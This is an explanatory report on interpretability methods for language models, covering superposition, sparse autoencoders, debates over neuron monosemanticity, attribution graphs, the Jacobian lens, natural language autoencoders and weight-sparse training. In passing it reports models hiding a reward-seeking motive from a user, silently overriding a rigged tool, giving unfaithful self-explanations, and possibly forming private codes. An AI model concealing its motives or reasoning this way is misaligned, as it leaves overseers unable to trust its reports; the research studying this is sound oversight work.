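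Two neurons are enough to show how this works, if we treat their activations as the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper. Two features can have perpendicular directions, so neither interferes with the other. Five features, A to E, can't all be perpendicular, but they can point, in order, to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. To read off a feature, the network multiplies each activation by that feature's coordinate for the same neuron and adds the two results. When only A is present, at strength 1, the reading for A is 1, the readings for its neighbours B and E are cos 72° = 0.31, and the readings for C and D are cos 144° = −0.81. When two features are present, their effects on each reading add up.

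| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the network ignores every reading below 0.35, it gets the first two rows right. In the last row, it wrongly detects B and misses both A and C. But such mistakes are rare if the features are rare. If each feature occurs independently in 1 per cent of inputs, two or more occur together in only about one input in 1,000.

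This arrangement also makes single neurons polysemantic. If A points along the first neuron's axis, that neuron has a positive value for A, B and E, which may be unrelated. A researcher who looked only at that neuron would see a confusing mix of features, although the network as a whole represents all five in an orderly way.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent rare features using fewer dimensions than features, and some of the networks arranged five features in this pentagon. Large networks have much more room, since two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically interfere by only about 0.03. The experiments showed that training can produce superposition, but they didn't show that superposition explained the cat and car neuron.

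### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers have to find the directions. The best-known method trains a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on a large collection of activations from the model. For one token's list of activations, x, it computes

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, which can't be negative. The autoencoder works it out from x using learned weights eᵢ and a learned threshold bᵢ. It then rebuilds the activations as x̂, by starting from a constant, c, and adding each feature's direction, dᵢ, in proportion to that feature's strength. The directions all have length 1, and there are usually many more of them than there are numbers in x. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity small:

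loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild x perfectly from countless arbitrary mixtures of directions. The penalty favours explanations that use few features. In the pentagon example, B alone produces activations of 0.31 and 0.95. Describing these by the two neurons' axes gives a penalty of (0.31 + 0.95)λ = 1.26λ, while using B's own direction gives a penalty of only λ, so training favours B.

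The penalty can also favour the wrong features. Suppose "red" and "square" are perpendicular features that often occur together. When both are present, the penalty is 2λ if the autoencoder lists them separately, but only about 1.4λ (√2 times λ) if it uses a single "red square" direction. An autoencoder with spare features may therefore learn "red square" even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

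In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main commercial models. The largest of its three autoencoders had about 34 million features. Zvi notes in *i am the golden gate bridge* that the researchers found these features easier to interpret than individual neurons. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers turned it up far beyond its normal range, Claude claimed to be the bridge. Time's *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long* describes another feature associated with unsafe code. Claude wrote code with an exploitable bug when the researchers turned this feature up, and harmless code when they suppressed it.

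These interventions showed that the features can influence what the model does. But the dictionary was incomplete. The researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Claude could list all of them. About 65 per cent of the 34 million features never fired on the text the researchers checked.

### Reasons to doubt the features

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results on a practical task and then gave this line of research lower priority, though it had seemed for a while that a larger dictionary might fill the gaps. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect prompts from users with harmful intentions, including jailbreaks unlike those in the training examples. They compared ordinary probes, trained on the model's raw activations, with probes that could use only an autoencoder's features. The ordinary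 probes did better on the unfamiliar prompts. If the features had been the model's real concepts, we would expect a detector built from them to do better on new kinds of prompt, because it would rely on harmful intent itself rather than whatever happened to accompany it in the training examples.

The features are still useful. An ordinary probe needs labelled examples of what it detects, whereas a researcher can browse a dictionary of features for things nobody thought to label. Even a vague feature can be good enough for some repairs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They inspected the features it relied on and switched off those that seemed to be about gender. The classifier then relied much more on profession, although they had given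 it no examples of female professors or male nurses.

When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers, whose weights were still random, the features scored about as well on common measures of interpretability as features from trained transformers. One likely reason is that even a random network receives real text. The same word always enters as the same list of numbers, and random weights scramble that list without erasing the pattern, so an autoencoder can find a clear feature for a word that the network makes no use of. The researchers did find that some features in trained models, especially more complex ones, clearly came from learned computation, but a clear label is not by itself evidence that a feature reflects a learned mechanism.

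The features an autoencoder finds also change from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same part of the same model, Llama 3 8B, with the same data, varying only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, but they shared only about 30 per cent of them. The rest may still be real, since a model may have far more features than one autoencoder can hold. But a researcher who finds no feature for deception in one autoencoder can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception, because another run might find one.

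Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the field's disappointment by 2025. Features that had seemed clearly defined turned out to be vague on closer inspection. For instance, a feature labelled "God" might fire on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion, so predictions based on the label would often be wrong.

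### Concepts that lie on curves

Some concepts take more than one direction to represent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that several language models place the days of the week around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and do the same with the months. When the researchers moved the activations to another point on the circle, the models' answers to questions such as "Which day comes two days after Monday?" changed to match. The adding transformer's representation of numbers is also circular.

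A sparse autoencoder can give each day of the week its own direction and reconstruct the model's activations well. But seven separate features don't show the order of the days, which a forecaster needs to predict the model's answer. For a quantity that varies continuously, such as an angle, the autoencoder has to divide the curve that represents it into pieces, and the number of pieces depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary rather than on the model.

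Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives examples from image models in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. A model represents a rabbit across several dimensions, with the ears in one region and the face in another. When researchers tracked a model's activations over a film of a walking wolf, the activations traced a path that matched the wolf's movement. Balsam expects researchers to need several tools, including one for the lists of numbers that pass between layers and another for attention. He thinks MLPs may be fairly easy to study as they are.

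### The neurons reconsidered

Balsam's remark about MLPs reflects a wider return to studying neurons, which researchers had given up on. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as the features of a sparse autoencoder. That removes one reason for training the autoencoder as a second network, though a short list of neurons is only useful if people can tell what the neurons do.

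*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) measures how closely a neuron's activity is tied to a single kind of input, using MLPs trained on inputs that fall into known clusters. It squares the neuron's activation, averages the square over each cluster, and calculates what share of the total comes from the cluster in which the neuron specialises. A neuron whose averages are 9, 0.5 and 0.5 has a share of 90 per cent. By this measure, a substantial fraction of the specialised neurons were monosemantic. The method requires knowing the clusters in advance, and nobody has a list of them for human language.

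Cammarata made the boldest case for neurons in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, started OpenAI's project to label neurons, and now works at Goodfire. He argues that he and others misread the evidence for superposition. His main example is the cat and car neuron. He opened the grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and this time asked what single thing they might all show. He decided that the neuron detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car.

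The new label makes predictions that "cats and cars" doesn't. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases support the new label, because someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would have no reason to expect a response to a pool table. In a stricter test, one person would write down the label and another would choose new images before seeing how the neuron responds to them.

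Such tests matter because people are good at finding a common thread after the fact. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, Dean Ball invents a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. These seem unrelated until someone notices that Italy makes or grows all of them. The link to Italy would be a real discovery if the neuron also fired for other Italian products and did not fire for shotguns from elsewhere. Without such a check, the label might reflect only the ingenuity of the person who wrote it.

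Cammarata calls the process behind most of these cases recursive generalisation. A neuron begins by responding to one pattern and, as training continues, comes to respond to related ones. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In another model, he found a neuron that fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words and the Bengali fitted too, although he had expected an arbitrary mixture.

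Superposition would group features because they rarely occur together and so rarely interfere, whereas recursive generalisation would group them because the network treats them as similar. If Cammarata is right, a neuron's known meanings are a limited guide to its unknown ones. Someone who knew only that a neuron detected "iy" would be unlikely to predict that it also fired on "do it yourself".

He doesn't attribute every confusing neuron to this process. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* summarises his other explanations, including design faults that hindered learning in the deeper layers of early networks, poor tools for picturing what neurons respond to, and evaluation methods that could mistake a plausible explanation for a correct one. He also expects progress to speed up, because each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours could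 be doing, like an answer in a crossword, and because larger models tend to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise.

### What the 90 per cent measures

The essay gives estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Cammarata as estimating that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of weights.

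A pole is one end of a neuron's range, positive or negative. In GPT-2 XL, the non-linear function turns strongly negative values into numbers close to zero, so only the positive end matters much. Neurons in Qwen3-32B work differently. Each one multiplies two quantities:

activation = g(gate · x) × (in · x)

The first quantity acts as a gate, controlling how much of the second gets through, and the second can be positive or negative. The neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, with opposite effects on what the MLP adds to the token's list. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), which uses a method that works from the neuron's weights, also describes each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

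Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 per cent of neurons have one main job at both poles. Even in these neurons, the two jobs may be unrelated. Counting poles is reasonable, since the sign of the activation shows which job is active, but it doesn't mean that 90 per cent of neurons have a single meaning.

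Mowshowitz points out that the 90 per cent is not directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent from 2023, though news reports often put the two side by side. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata also re-examined GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. The 70 per cent and 1.7 per cent figures are for the same model but come from different tests.

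| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |
| What was counted | neurons | neurons | neuron poles |
| Standard | guesses based on the explanation closely match real activations | one main meaning | one main job, often with small offshoots |

The 2023 standard was a test of prediction. Suppose a neuron detects only sarcasm. Someone who knows just the label "sarcasm" may misjudge how strongly the neuron fires on each word, in which case the neuron would fail the 2023 test but pass the 2026 one. Part of the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent surely reflects better explanations, because the tools have improved enormously, but nobody can say how much until someone scores the new explanations by the 2023 standard. The sample of 500 leaves a margin of error of only about four percentage points, so it is not the main problem.

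The older test is more useful for judging whether understanding improves prediction, because it measures how accurately a description of a neuron's main job predicts the neuron's activity on new text. A forecaster needs to know that accuracy, and a finding that a neuron has one main job describes only how the neuron is organised.

### The replies

The essay delighted some people outside the field. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought it might come to be seen as a major moment in scientific history. Many interpretability researchers were less excited. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples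 still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata's wording gives this objection some force. He writes that researchers should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats them as similar. By that rule, "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job. That may fairly describe how the neuron developed, but a researcher who sees it fire still has to work out which meaning is present, which was the practical problem with polysemantic neurons.

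He later changed what he said about his main example. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he clarified in a 30 October revision that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share a V shape. It also notes that the audit's percentages depend on the thresholds used. The revised claim is easier to defend than the claim that researchers had simply misidentified a V detector. It is also closer to the original finding, since he now disputes only whether the combination is arbitrary.

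Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He promised a technical companion paper on the language-model experiments, but it had not appeared when the essay came out. To check the audit, other researchers would need to know who or what judged each pole, how the judges decided that two jobs were related, and how much of a pole's activity its main job had to cover. Goodfire's ordinary commercial interest is another reason to want independent confirmation. Its business is interpretability, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026.

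Even so, the essay weakens a common argument for pessimism, that researchers can learn little by reading neurons one at a time because single neurons are arbitrary mixtures. The V-shape example suggests that at least some well-known mixtures were less arbitrary than they looked, and Arora and colleagues' work gives a separate reason to study neurons directly. Neither finding rules out superposition in the lists of numbers that pass between layers, which have far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons.

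### What correct labels would leave unpredicted

Even if Cammarata's most optimistic view is right and researchers eventually label every neuron accurately, they would still know more about what makes each neuron fire than about what its firing does. A neuron that fires on text about lying might help a model to lie, to detect a user's lies or to write dialogue for a dishonest character. Cammarata now thinks of neurons less as nouns than as "control flow", meaning that a neuron often lets some information through and keeps other information out. A label that covered this function would have to describe the neuron's effects as well as its triggers.

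A neuron's effect also depends on which other neurons fire with it. Nanda gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be correct, but someone who knew them would still not foresee the plan. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, which makes more than a trillion possible pairs, and most behaviour probably involves many more than two neurons. Nobody could examine every combination, so researchers would need a way to tell which ones matter.

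The small share of poles that remain unexplained could also be important. In a model of that size, 2 to 4 per cent is about 65,000 to 130,000 poles. If a behaviour depended on 50 poles, and researchers had an independent 97 per cent chance of understanding each one, they would understand all 50 only about 22 per cent of the time. Real gaps are unlikely to be independent. They might cluster in parts of the network that have little to do with dangerous behaviour, or in the parts that safety researchers most need to understand.

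Neuron labels also leave out attention, which has no neurons of this kind. A model might represent an instruction to keep a secret and a question about that secret with neurons that are easy to interpret, but whether it reveals the secret could still depend on how attention connects the two.

As with Deep Blue, someone who knew what every number in the network meant would still have to run the network to learn its next output. Labels could support less specific predictions, such as that a model will behave differently whenever a neuron for "this is a test" fires. To make such a prediction with any confidence, a researcher would have to trace how that neuron affects the answer through the rest of the network.

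## How a computation is traced and put into words

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing how features in a commercial language model affect one another as it produces an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others, and to the next token, on a single prompt.

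### Building an attribution graph

The researchers first train a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs. A sparse autoencoder would not do, because it describes the activations at one point without showing how the model got from there to the next. They use a transcoder instead, which receives the same input as an MLP and learns to produce the same output using only a few active features. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads a token's list of numbers at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The substitute's output at layer ℓ is

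ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

where a(ℓ′) holds the strengths of the features at layer ℓ′, and W(ℓ′→ℓ) holds learned weights that turn them into a contribution to layer ℓ. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The researchers then fit the substitute to one prompt. They run the real model, record where the substitute's output differs, and add each difference back as an "error node". They also fix attention at the values it had in the real model. The corrected substitute gives exactly the model's output on that prompt, but only because the error nodes, which nobody can interpret, correct its errors.

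With attention fixed, one feature's contribution to another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a weight. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5. It then contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.5 and another feature contributes −0.5, the total is 3. The "say Austin" feature becomes active if this total is above its threshold.

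Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so a program prunes the graph. It scores each feature by its influence on the answer along every path. If "Texas" supplies half of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 40 per cent of the input to the answer, that path gives "Texas" a score of 20 per cent. The program usually keeps roughly a tenth of the features, which together account for about 80 per cent of the influence. The researchers then label the remaining features and group those that play a similar role.

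The steps so far describe the substitute, which might reach the same answer as the model by a different route. The last step is therefore to suppress or boost a group of features in the real model and compare the effects with those the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects.

### From Dallas to Austin

When Haiku is given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answers "Austin". It might reach this answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

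Lindsey and colleagues found two paths from Dallas to Austin in the graph. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". The other connected Dallas directly to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

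In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so the model must have been using the intermediate step. Swapping in places that were not American states sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fitted the circuit less naturally.

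A second example is a plan that the model had not yet put into words. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made it write a different line, ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, the researchers switched on features for a word of their choice at the line break, and 70 per cent of the resulting lines ended with that word. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. The substitute may have lacked the right features for the rest, or the model may not always plan.

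### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them insight they judged satisfying on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, so they show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

The gap between the substitute and the model is also large. Ameisen and colleagues tested a substitute for a small 18-layer research model without error nodes. Its most likely next token matched the real model's on 50 per cent of test prompts. They had left out tokens that were easy for the model to predict, so the figure for ordinary text would presumably be higher. The error in reproducing MLP outputs was 11.5 per cent for the small model's substitute and 21.7 per cent for Haiku's.

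The researchers also made the same changes inside the small model and its error-corrected substitute. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer. A single link in a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain. The intervention tests are also fairly easy to pass, because the researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, try several ranges of layers and report the range with the largest effect. This can confirm that "Texas" promotes "Austin", but it doesn't test the exact strengths of the links in the graph.

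Holding attention fixed also leaves a gap in the explanation. When a user asked Haiku in which of three years the Second World War ended, it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because of a feature that was active after the letter B in the question. This explains almost nothing, because the model used attention for the important step, picking out 1945.

The method can fail completely on unusual inputs. Haiku refused a request, written with jumbled letters and capitals, to write password-stealing software. The researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal, because nearly all the important nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes. The substitute had learned from ordinary text and performed worst on text that differed from it. This is a serious weakness for forecasting, because outside testers most need help with unusual inputs.

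### The Jacobian lens

A quicker method shows which words an activation makes the model more likely to use. Its predecessor, the logit lens, takes a token's list of numbers from a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which scores every possible next token. The results from earlier layers are often gibberish, because the model represents things differently there. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by measuring how small changes at a middle layer affect the final one:

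J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Here h_ℓ(t) is the list for token t at layer ℓ, and h_final(t′) is the final list for the same token or a later one. The derivative is a grid of numbers, called a Jacobian, showing how much each number in the final list changes when a number in the earlier list changes slightly. The researchers average these grids over many positions in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, they multiply it by J(ℓ) and apply the model's usual final step to get a ranked list of words. They do not have to train a second network.

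The averaging separates what an activation represents from how it affects the output on one particular prompt. On the Dallas prompt, an activation for Texas makes "Austin" more likely, but only because the correct answer is a state capital. Over many prompts, that effect should mostly cancel out and leave a general tendency to mention Texas.

In one demonstration, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted to five in its reply, but while it did so, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness".

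The J-space is the researchers' name for the activations they can build by adding together a few of the lens's directions, though they acknowledge that their limit on how many counts as "a few" is somewhat arbitrary. They compare it to the global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory is a small selection of information that the brain makes available to many processes at once. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but struggled with more complex reasoning. The comparison concerns how the model uses information, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, points out that the work does not settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

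The theory also led to an unusual prediction. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say something different when interrupted should also change how it behaves when nobody interrupts. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations without the interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement. This is better evidence than a plausible word list, because the prediction could easily have failed.

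In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts named by a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. Most of the model's features are also outside the J-space, so the absence of "lie" from the list is not evidence of honesty. Even a correct list can be ambiguous. If "fake" appears while a model reads an email, the model might be representing the email, the whole situation, or its own planned reply as fake.

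### Natural language autoencoders

Sentences can remove that ambiguity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models to turn activations into paragraphs and back again. Both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. The researchers measure success by the share of the variation in activations that survives the round trip:

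FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the real activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Training first uses summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, which brings the two models' score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, and this raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions still lose 20 to 40 per cent of the variation.

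The reward does not require the descriptions to mean what they appear to mean, so the two models could in principle develop a private code, for instance by encoding information in the order of the paragraphs. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

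The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched something that affected the model's behaviour. They gave the line about the carrot to Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Haiku, and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. In that description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though only about half of the attempts worked and some of the resulting lines were odd.

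That test has a weakness, since adding a direction for "mouse" might make a model say "mouse" even if it hadn't been planning a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions indicated that it would earn a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions did. The researchers then edited only the reward in the descriptions, so that even numbers earned a penalty, and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction.

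The method has helped researchers find the cause of a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language, often before anything in the prompt hinted at it. The researchers therefore suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

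### When a fluent description is wrong

A language model can give a convincing explanation of its own arithmetic that doesn't match how it did the arithmetic. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to add 36 and 59, the attribution graph showed two parallel processes. One estimated the sum at about 92, the other computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Haiku's reply was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. People explain addition this way, and the model presumably learned the explanation from them, separately from learning to add.

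A verbaliser is also a language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its descriptions often contained false claims. One description of a text about Korean historical records cited a chronicle that the text never mentioned. More training did not reduce the error rate. One reason may be that a false detail can still help the reconstructor, since naming the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty points it towards Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction most on average, and removing a false claim on a related subject harmed it more than removing a false claim on an unrelated subject. These differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

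Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about its details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes. But they found these patterns by comparing the descriptions with the input text. Claims that the model suspects a trick or intends to mislead can't be checked this way, and nobody has shown that the same patterns hold for them.

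The verbaliser's descriptions may also be guesses. If an activation reveals that the prompt is about a suspicious email, a capable language model can infer that a reader would probably be suspicious and write that. The researchers tested descriptions against facts they already knew, such as a user's occupation implied by the context, but they acknowledge that an ordinary language model given the full prompt would probably do well on those tests too. Even a true description would not improve a forecast if someone could have guessed it from the prompt.

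The best safeguard is to check a description by a method that doesn't rely on a language model's account. In one case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculating tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a later feature for the tool's answer. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. That conclusion is less secure because it rests on the descriptions alone.

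### Training a model to be readable

All these methods interpret models that developers trained without any concern for readability. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI described an alternative in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They limited the connections between neurons by forcing most of the weights to be zero throughout training, whereas the earlier SoLU networks limited how many neurons were active at once. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron was connected to just a few others.

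They trained these small transformers on Python code and studied simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a set level. They replaced each removed part's activation with its average value, so it could no longer carry information about the prompt. The remaining parts formed the circuit for the task.

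The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. An early MLP produces one signal that a quotation mark is present and another for whether it is single or double. Later, attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. The circuit could do the task with the rest of the model fixed at its average values, and removing the circuit's few connections made the model fail. This explanation is much closer to the full account of the adding transformer than anything researchers have found in Claude.

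Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At that rate, a model that would normally cost $10 million to train would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Making the models larger improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

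Understanding a sparse model also doesn't explain the ordinary models people use, because the two may have learned different mechanisms. Gao and colleagues tried to address this by training links that translate activations between an ordinary model and a sparse one, though they describe the results as preliminary. Barez and colleagues list several other ways to design models that are easier to read, including making attention sparse, but a developer would need a strong reason to accept drawbacks anywhere near as large as these in a commercial model.

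### AI agents as researchers

Researchers have used language models to label neurons and features since at least 2023. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes used such labels as a starting point, but generally found human-written labels more reliable. They also tried to automate the grouping of features, but no method worked well enough for all their cases.

People also mislabel features. While studying addition, the researchers thought a feature was for sums ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could correct this by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. There is no comparable list of every case for a feature connected with refusing requests.

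An agent can run experiments as well as produce labels. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues gave a language model tools for generating and editing images and for measuring how a neuron in an image model responded to them. The agent proposed what the neuron detected, designed images to test the idea and revised its description based on the results. The researchers checked its descriptions by using them to produce new images that should or should not activate the neuron. They also tested the agent on artificial neurons they had built, for which they knew the correct descriptions.

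Researchers can learn what mistakes an agent tends to make by testing it on problems whose answers they already know. *FIND* (2023), a benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues, gives agents functions whose inner workings the researchers know but the agents can't see. Agents based on GPT-4 often worked out what a function did in general but missed that it behaved differently over a small part of its range. An agent that made the same mistake with a language model could describe the model's usual behaviour well but overlook a rare, dangerous exception.

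By 2026, language models were also doing much of the checking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract claims from descriptions and judge whether they were true of the text. Another automated grader judged whether descriptions indicated that a model recognised it was being tested, and it agreed with two of the authors on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. This agreement shows that the grader interprets descriptions much as people do, but not that the descriptions are true. If one version of Claude writes a false but plausible account, another may rate it as plausible for the same reasons. An intervention is a better check because its result does not depend on what a grader rates as plausible. The team also found that agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model identified the cause more often when they were given descriptions.

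### Scale, labour and completeness

The methods differ greatly in the size of model they can handle and in how much they explain:

| Method | Scale reached | Work required | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | Claude Opus 4.6 | Train a substitute, then analyse each prompt by hand | Steps leading to one token | Attention; anything in error nodes |
| Jacobian lens | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average over 1,000 prompts, then read off words | Ranked list of words | Features outside the J-space; early layers |
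| Natural language autoencoders | Claude Opus 4.6 | Train two language models, then generate text for each activation | Paragraphs about one activation | False details; 20–40% of variation |
| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | Train a new model at 100–1,000 times the usual computation | Small, nearly complete circuit for a simple task | Models already in use |

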